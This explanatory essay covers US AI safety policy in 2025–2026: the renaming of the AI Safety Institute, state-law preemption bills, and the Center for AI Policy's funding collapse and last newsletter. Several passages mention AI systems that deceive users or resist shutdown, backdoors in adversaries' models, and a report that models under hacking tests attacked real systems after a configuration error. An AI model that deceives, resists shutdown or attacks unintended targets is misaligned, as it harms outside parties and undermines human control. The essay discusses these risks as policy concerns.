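AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Under President Biden, AISI tested new models with the companies that made them, but it had no power to block a release. Its 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

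In February 2025, news outlets reported that the administration planned to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, from NIST as part of the cuts led by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Green-Lowe objected in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025). Green-Lowe pointed out that the government had only just begun serious work on AI safety, so most of its experts on catastrophic risk had recently arrived from private companies and were still on probation. The dismissals could therefore empty the AI Safety Institute, whereas an older office would lose only a few newcomers. Green-Lowe thought the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security "immense," since the government would lose the people best able to tell when an AI system might contribute to a nuclear or biological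 disaster.

The point about probationary staff was good and did not depend on any view about how dangerous AI is. Green-Lowe weakened it by calling AISI "the only office protecting us against catastrophe," a line Fortune (2025) quoted, although the Energy and Homeland Security Departments also worked on AI risks. But AISI was fragile then. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST had no permanent director either. AISI narrowly escaped major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

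CAIP had taken a position on a new name before the American institute was renamed. After Britain turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) said that American officials were free to do the same, as long as the institute kept working on both people misusing AI and AI systems failing or behaving badly on their own. CAIP compared an exclusive focus on misuse to checking an airplane's pilot and ignoring the airplane. It worried in particular about systems that deceive their users or resist being shut down, and about malfunctions in power grids, financial markets or weapons.

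### The new mandate

On May 29, Axios reported that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release listed largely the same responsibilities for it as before. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the office inside NIST with the same main work. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with AI developers, evaluate models for capabilities that might threaten national security, and help write guidelines and voluntary standards. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

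Some of CAISI's duties had a new emphasis. It was to assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' models, and track how American and rival systems compared. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was odd because AISI's standards had been voluntary.

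Many observers saw mainly a change of name. FedScoop, which covers federal technology, said the office's primary role was "more or less the same." Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, welcomed the announcement. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who called it a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and said that lawmakers now had to provide enough resources and authority.

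Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the administration had retreated from a policy of reducing long-term risk and answering to the public toward one that put innovation, speed and global competition first.

The list of tasks supports Carson on testing models for dangerous capabilities, the part of AISI's work closest to CAIP's concerns. The scope of the mandate supports Carvão and colleagues, since the 2025 statement omits public safety and individual rights, which were both in the 2024 strategy. On CAIP's own test from February, CAISI passed on misuse but did poorly on the other half. The statement directs it to look for covert behavior in adversaries' systems but mentions no comparable danger from American ones, such as deception or loss of human control. The words "such as" in the statement leave room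 for CAISI to study those risks anyway, though a short-staffed office will usually start with the risks listed in its mandate.

Kraus could not have reported the announcement in issue 77 if the newsletter kept to its weekly schedule. The issue cites Nvidia's quarterly results, released on May 28, and probably appeared within a day or two of them. At most, Kraus could have included the Axios report about the earlier name, but the farewell issue had no news stories. CAIP's publication list has no entry on the renaming, although CAIP had set out its conditions for a name change less than four months earlier.

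### Preemption since the Senate vote

Republicans returned to preemption within months. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported on November 21 that House leaders were preparing a new proposal while Trump considered an executive order. Transformer reported that Trump signed the order in December. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also revived the broadband idea by directing the Commerce Department to withhold some BEAD money from states whose AI laws the department found too burdensome. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

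The bills that followed in 2026 combined preemption with new federal requirements for AI companies. In June Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe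 models* (2026).

| Proposal | Limit on state AI laws | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| House text, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcement | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Five years, with exemptions, tied to broadband money | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three years, for laws on model development | Developers address and disclose catastrophic risks |
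| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models |

Neither 2026 draft had become law by early December. The Senate version is much closer to what CAIP had wanted than anything Congress was considering in 2025, and a group with CAIP's priorities could reasonably accept preemption on those terms. Meanwhile, the states kept legislating. *AI Policy Update* (Forrest and Caravello, 2026) discusses Colorado's overhaul of its main AI law and attempts in Maine and elsewhere to pause data center construction.

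### CAISI and model testing in 2026

Forrest and Caravello also describe new agreements the federal government made with developers in the spring of 2026 for voluntary testing of frontier models. Chris Fall became CAISI's director in April and resigned in July, and NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026).

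In August the administration settled the details of voluntary tests meant to measure how well the most advanced American models can hack, but had not yet discussed them with the companies. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems. The White House had still not published the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outside researchers could not judge whether the tests were any good.

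The 2025 mandate included hacking among the risks it named, so the tests fit it well, but the breaches fit it less well. In Anthropic's cases, the company was testing its models' hacking skills, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, where they attacked real systems. No criminal was using the models. A test of how well a model can hack would not show whether it will attack the wrong target without being told to. CAIP had asked the institute to keep studying that kind of failure.

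## How the Center for AI Policy closed and what its last issue said

In May 2025, while House Republicans were moving the moratorium toward a vote, CAIP was running out of money. By June it had stopped most of its work, and it did not last long enough to lobby on the bills of 2026.

### The appeal for money

Green-Lowe announced the shortage in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warning that CAIP would close unless it found new funding within 30 days. The post dates from May, probably the first half, because Green-Lowe still expected someone in Congress to introduce a whistleblower bill "in the next few weeks," and Kraus reported that bill's introduction in the week of May 19. CAIP had about $150,000 in cash and needed at least $133,000 a month, or $1.6 million a year. Nearly all of that was for the pay and health insurance of ten people, whom CAIP could keep only until the end of the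 month.

CAIP's income was far below that. *Support CAIP's 3-Month Project on Reducing Chem-Bio AI Risk*, its application on the charity funding site Manifund, lists the previous 12 months' receipts as $288,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $250,000 from one private donor and $7,000 from smaller donors. The total of $545,000 would have lasted about four months.

In the same application, CAIP asked for $400,000, with a minimum of $50,000, to alert Congress to the danger that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons. The larger sum is almost exactly three months of CAIP's minimum budget, and CAIP said the money would pay core staff salaries, so the request was mostly to keep the organization alive. Green-Lowe also hoped for grants from the Future of Life Institute, which would not announce its decision until June, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which would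 probably not pay until the autumn.

Green-Lowe ruled out shrinking CAIP. Two lobbyists already had to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. They also needed policy experts and organizers to support them, because congressional offices kept asking whom CAIP represented and what other groups thought of its bill. CAIP's own record weakens that argument. The group had reached ten employees only in January 2025 and had averaged about six, and Green-Lowe was proud of how much it had done at that size. Six people would still have cost perhaps $80,000 a month when CAIP was raising about $45,000, but cutting staff earlier would have kept it open longer.

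In the comments on *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, the copy of the appeal on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader reported donating $10,000 and another $30,000, together enough for about nine days of CAIP's spending. Another commenter would not donate alone but would have joined a "compact" that released the money only if the total reached a set amount. Manifund worked roughly that way, since CAIP would get nothing there unless pledges reached $50,000, but that minimum would cover less than two weeks of spending.

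### The last projects

Joe Kwon's report *AI Agents* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) accompanied the center's May panel on the same subject. Agents are AI systems that can plan tasks, use outside tools and work for hours or days with little guidance. Kwon worried that criminals would use them for cyberattacks, that people would gradually hand over decisions until they had lost control of them, and that agents would replace workers faster than earlier software had.

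Kwon's main proposal was an "Autonomy Passport." Before releasing an agent with advanced capabilities, such as handling money, controlling devices or running code, a company would register it with the federal government. The company would describe what the agent could do, where it could operate, how it had been tested and whom to contact in an emergency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could suspend a dangerous deployment. A doctor, grid engineer or other responsible person would have to approve any action that might endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. Federal agencies would report each year on lost jobs and wages.

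The approval rule is the best of these ideas because it applies to the dangerous action, whatever product performs it. The passport looks too broad, because every coding agent runs code, even though CAIP said its measures would not affect low-risk innovation. One such agent is Jules, which Google had just opened to the public when Kraus listed it in issue 76. CAIP's model bill, by comparison, exempted smaller developers.

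Claudia Wilson, CAIP's senior policy analyst, finished estimating that bill's combined cost to government and industry. Kraus announced the estimate but did not give the figure, which congressional offices were bound to ask for. Kwon also published an article urging AI companies to adopt shared, open methods of evaluating their models, and an episode of the CAIP podcast was still to come.

### Issue 77

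In the farewell issue, sent around the end of May, Kraus wrote that CAIP was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding" and that new donations might still revive it. He then discussed three longer trends that he said reflected CAIP's core beliefs.

The section on AI's abilities lists 32 things AI could already do. Kraus wrote that many of these systems would have looked like science fiction to people 75 years ago. One model had learned, from a single prompt, to translate English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Others could predict the structures of large biological molecules, solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at silver-medal level, or advise patients by text chat about as well as primary care doctors. The list also includes booking a restaurant, playing Pokémon Red and preserving Darth Vader's voice.

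The list shows that AI can do much more than homework, but it makes a weak case for CAIP's program because a congressional aide could finish it impressed and not at all worried. It includes nothing on hacking or weapons, which is odd because that spring CAIP was telling donors that the best models already matched or exceeded people's laboratory expertise in chemistry and biology.

Kraus then wrote that in 2012, researchers trained one of the world's best AI models on two chips, whereas the top models of 2025 used tens of thousands. More computing power lets developers train a model on more data, which improves its performance, and run more experiments, which helps them find algorithms that get more out of each chip.

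Most of the spending figures that follow are plans. OpenAI's Stargate Project intended to invest $500 billion over four years, the European Union hoped to mobilize €200 billion, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of more than $300 billion in 2025. Adding these figures together may count some data centers more than once. Kraus's best evidence was Nvidia's data center revenue, because customers had actually paid that money. It had risen from $3.3 billion a quarter to $39.1 billion in just over three years. He also cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centers would use between 6.7 and 12 percent of US electricity by 2028.

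The section on Congress begins with the AI legislation it had passed since December 2023. Kraus used a generous definition, counting defense programs, money for the Pentagon to adopt AI, a law to speed up nuclear power, an environmental exemption for chip factories, the law that might ban TikTok, and the Take It Down Act against sexual images published without consent. None of these laws required developers to test powerful models before releasing them.

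Kraus contrasted these laws with eight bipartisan bills that CAIP had endorsed and Congress had not passed.

| Bill | What it would do, according to Kraus |
|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protect AI workers who report dangers or violations |
| Chip Security Act | Require location verification on exported AI chips |
| VET AI Act | Support standards for outside assessments of AI systems |
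| CREATE AI Act | Widen access to computing power for AI |
| Secure AI Act | Improve government monitoring of AI security incidents |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Improve standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA |
| Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act | Direct the health secretary to address biological threats from misuse of AI |
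| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Create federal oversight of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks |

Kraus urged Congress to pass the bills "without delay," but didn't explain that at least two had lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. Lawmakers had introduced the DNA screening bill in 2024 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December of that year. CAIP wrote in its Manifund application of "reintroducing and passing" the biosecurity measures. It is unclear how far the six bills other than the whistleblower and chip bills have advanced since.

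The DNA bill shows why a small group might endorse legislation. Someone could use AI to design a dangerous protein and then order the matching DNA by mail. Green-Lowe said the bill would have provided $5 million to develop checks on buyers, and that CAIP was the only organization listed as an endorser. He was less enthusiastic about the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which addressed people misusing AI to make weapons but not the risk that an AI system might itself act against human interests.

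For the last quotation of the week, Kraus reused one from issue 4 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "Incentives are superpowers; set them carefully."

### Why the money stopped

In 2024, raising money was the easy part of Green-Lowe's job. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and it took about 80 hours to recruit an employee but only one hour to raise the money for that person's salary. In 2025, CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe named eight funders who had turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and the Long-Term Future Fund. He said none of them had offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money.

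This was at least partly a planning failure, because CAIP had hired up to ten people based on quick gifts that nobody had promised to repeat. Green-Lowe denied that it was a planning failure.

He blamed the funders' general outlook. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series that began with the appeal, he estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He wrote that good policy ideas do not spread on their own and that most governance research is too abstract to help a congressional office. He thought funders missed this because they mostly employed academic researchers and judged grants too informally.

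A former CAIP employee who reviewed the closure in September 2025 made a rough guess that advocacy received under 3 percent of AI safety funding. Publicly listed grants suggested less than 2 percent, but after allowing for unreported gifts, the former employee was 90 percent confident that the share lay between 1 and 15 percent. The estimate covers lobbying groups with CAIP's tax status, 501(c)(4), which lets a nonprofit campaign for particular laws but means donors cannot deduct their gifts. Many foundations cannot give to such groups at all, so a low share reflects tax law as well as funders' preferences.

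Neglect of advocacy cannot explain the timing, though, because if funders had always undervalued lobbying, CAIP should have struggled in 2024 too. The former employee also reported that Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to one group that lobbies on AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and that the Future of Life Institute had funded another, Encode, so some funders were willing to pay for advocacy but chose other groups.

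The former employee's account is more convincing because it includes CAIP's own mistakes. People familiar with the funders said CAIP had hired too fast, put employees in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The former employee began the review expecting to blame funders' opposition to advocacy but came to give CAIP's mistakes more weight. Green-Lowe's appeal supports part of this account, describing a founding team of four volunteers with no political experience, most of whom quit soon after CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023.

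Thomas Larsen, CAIP's first chief executive, was one of those who left, departing in spring 2024. A reader suspected that donors had trusted Larsen personally, and Green-Lowe agreed that they had given his departure far too much weight. He said Larsen had found political change harder than expected and wanted to do research and forecasting instead. A donor should consider a founder's change of mind about whether lobbying can work in time, but should not decide on that alone. CAIP kept receiving money for some months after Larsen left.

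Other readers suspected the funders' motives. One pointed out that large AI safety donors often have money in AI companies or ties to people who do, which might make them reluctant to fund advocacy for laws that slow those companies down. This reader was unsure whether this had hurt CAIP and cited Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic who had helped fund CAIP, as a counterexample. Another reader wondered whether press coverage tying advocacy groups to their funders had scared donors away.

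The best objection to donating came from a commenter on *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, who warned of adverse selection. When every major funder has declined to fund a group, the few remaining donors are likely to be those who know least about its problems. Funders often have private information and little reason to publish it. Green-Lowe could fairly complain that he couldn't answer criticism he had never heard, but small donors couldn't judge that criticism either.

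Funders also had reasons to be cautious about any lobbying group. A clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan cause, lock in a bad law or take up time that congressional staff would have given to a better advocate. The former employee accepted that these risks justified a high bar for funding but thought funders had set it too high. CAIP worked with offices in both parties, and AI was likely to become a partisan issue with or without it. The worry about staff time seems weaker, since a staff member who has just learned about a risk may be more willing to take the next meeting.

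### What CAIP had to show for its work

Most of the evidence about CAIP's influence comes from CAIP itself. Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings in under two years, or about four a week. CAIP also held eight briefings on Capitol Hill, which the former employee said reached more than 150 staff members. The newsletter had over 2,000 followers, and CAIP told donors that 100 of its subscribers worked for Congress, which is about one reader in twenty.

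These numbers measure effort, but Green-Lowe had better evidence of CAIP's influence in three draft bills whose sponsors accepted its edits. He gave examples of the kind of change CAIP had proposed, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. He would not name the congressional offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. None of the bills passed. CAIP also told donors that the AI Safety Institute had used its comments when revising guidance on the misuse of AI models.

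Green-Lowe did not expect quick results. Congress might ignore AI for years and then act within weeks of a disaster, as it did with the Patriot Act after September 11, 2001, and CAIP wanted its bill and its contacts to be ready. He thought the AI safety movement had wasted such a chance in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed and nobody had a concrete policy to offer. This is a sensible reason to write a bill long before it can pass, but until a crisis comes, donors may struggle to tell a well-prepared group from an ineffective one.

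At least one major donor tried to get around this by asking how much good a group's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP's laws were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do far more good. This reply left out how much CAIP raised the laws' chance of passing. The value of a donation to CAIP is that increase multiplied by the good the laws would do, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the increase. The former employee conceded that CAIP's impact was essentially unknown.

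### After the newsletter

The newsletter's last post, which recommended *The Output*, described CAIP's situation as "still evolving" in its opening lines, which Reletter preserves. CAIP kept a small reserve to review important federal bills confidentially and to support its network of college AI safety groups. On its donation page, CAIP says that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000 in all.

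Kraus had hoped to keep writing similar analysis independently. Instead he went to Lawfare to write about AI on a Tarbell fellowship for journalists, and then became an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety, according to Lawfare. That center's *AI Safety Newsletter* was still appearing in November 2026, when Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) covered a clash among AI safety advocates over strategy.

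Readers who want more frequent policy news can also get a daily email from the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group. Its founder, Daniel Colson, began the email as a morning brief for internal use, according to the institute's *Your day in AI policy starts here*.

By late 2026, no group had clearly emerged to replace CAIP as a lobby. In September 2025, the former employee knew of several groups pressing Congress on AI, but none that was developing a comprehensive safety bill and openly arguing for it on the grounds of catastrophic risk. PauseAI US was just as blunt about the danger, but it wanted a global treaty banning the most powerful systems. The former employee had put together a package of CAIP's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a "CAIP 2.0."

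CAIP had warned donors that no other organization would "pick up the torch." Even without CAIP, members of Congress, including the sponsors of the Frontier Act, backed its central proposal of compulsory outside audits. A 2026 draft described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would require such audits for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.
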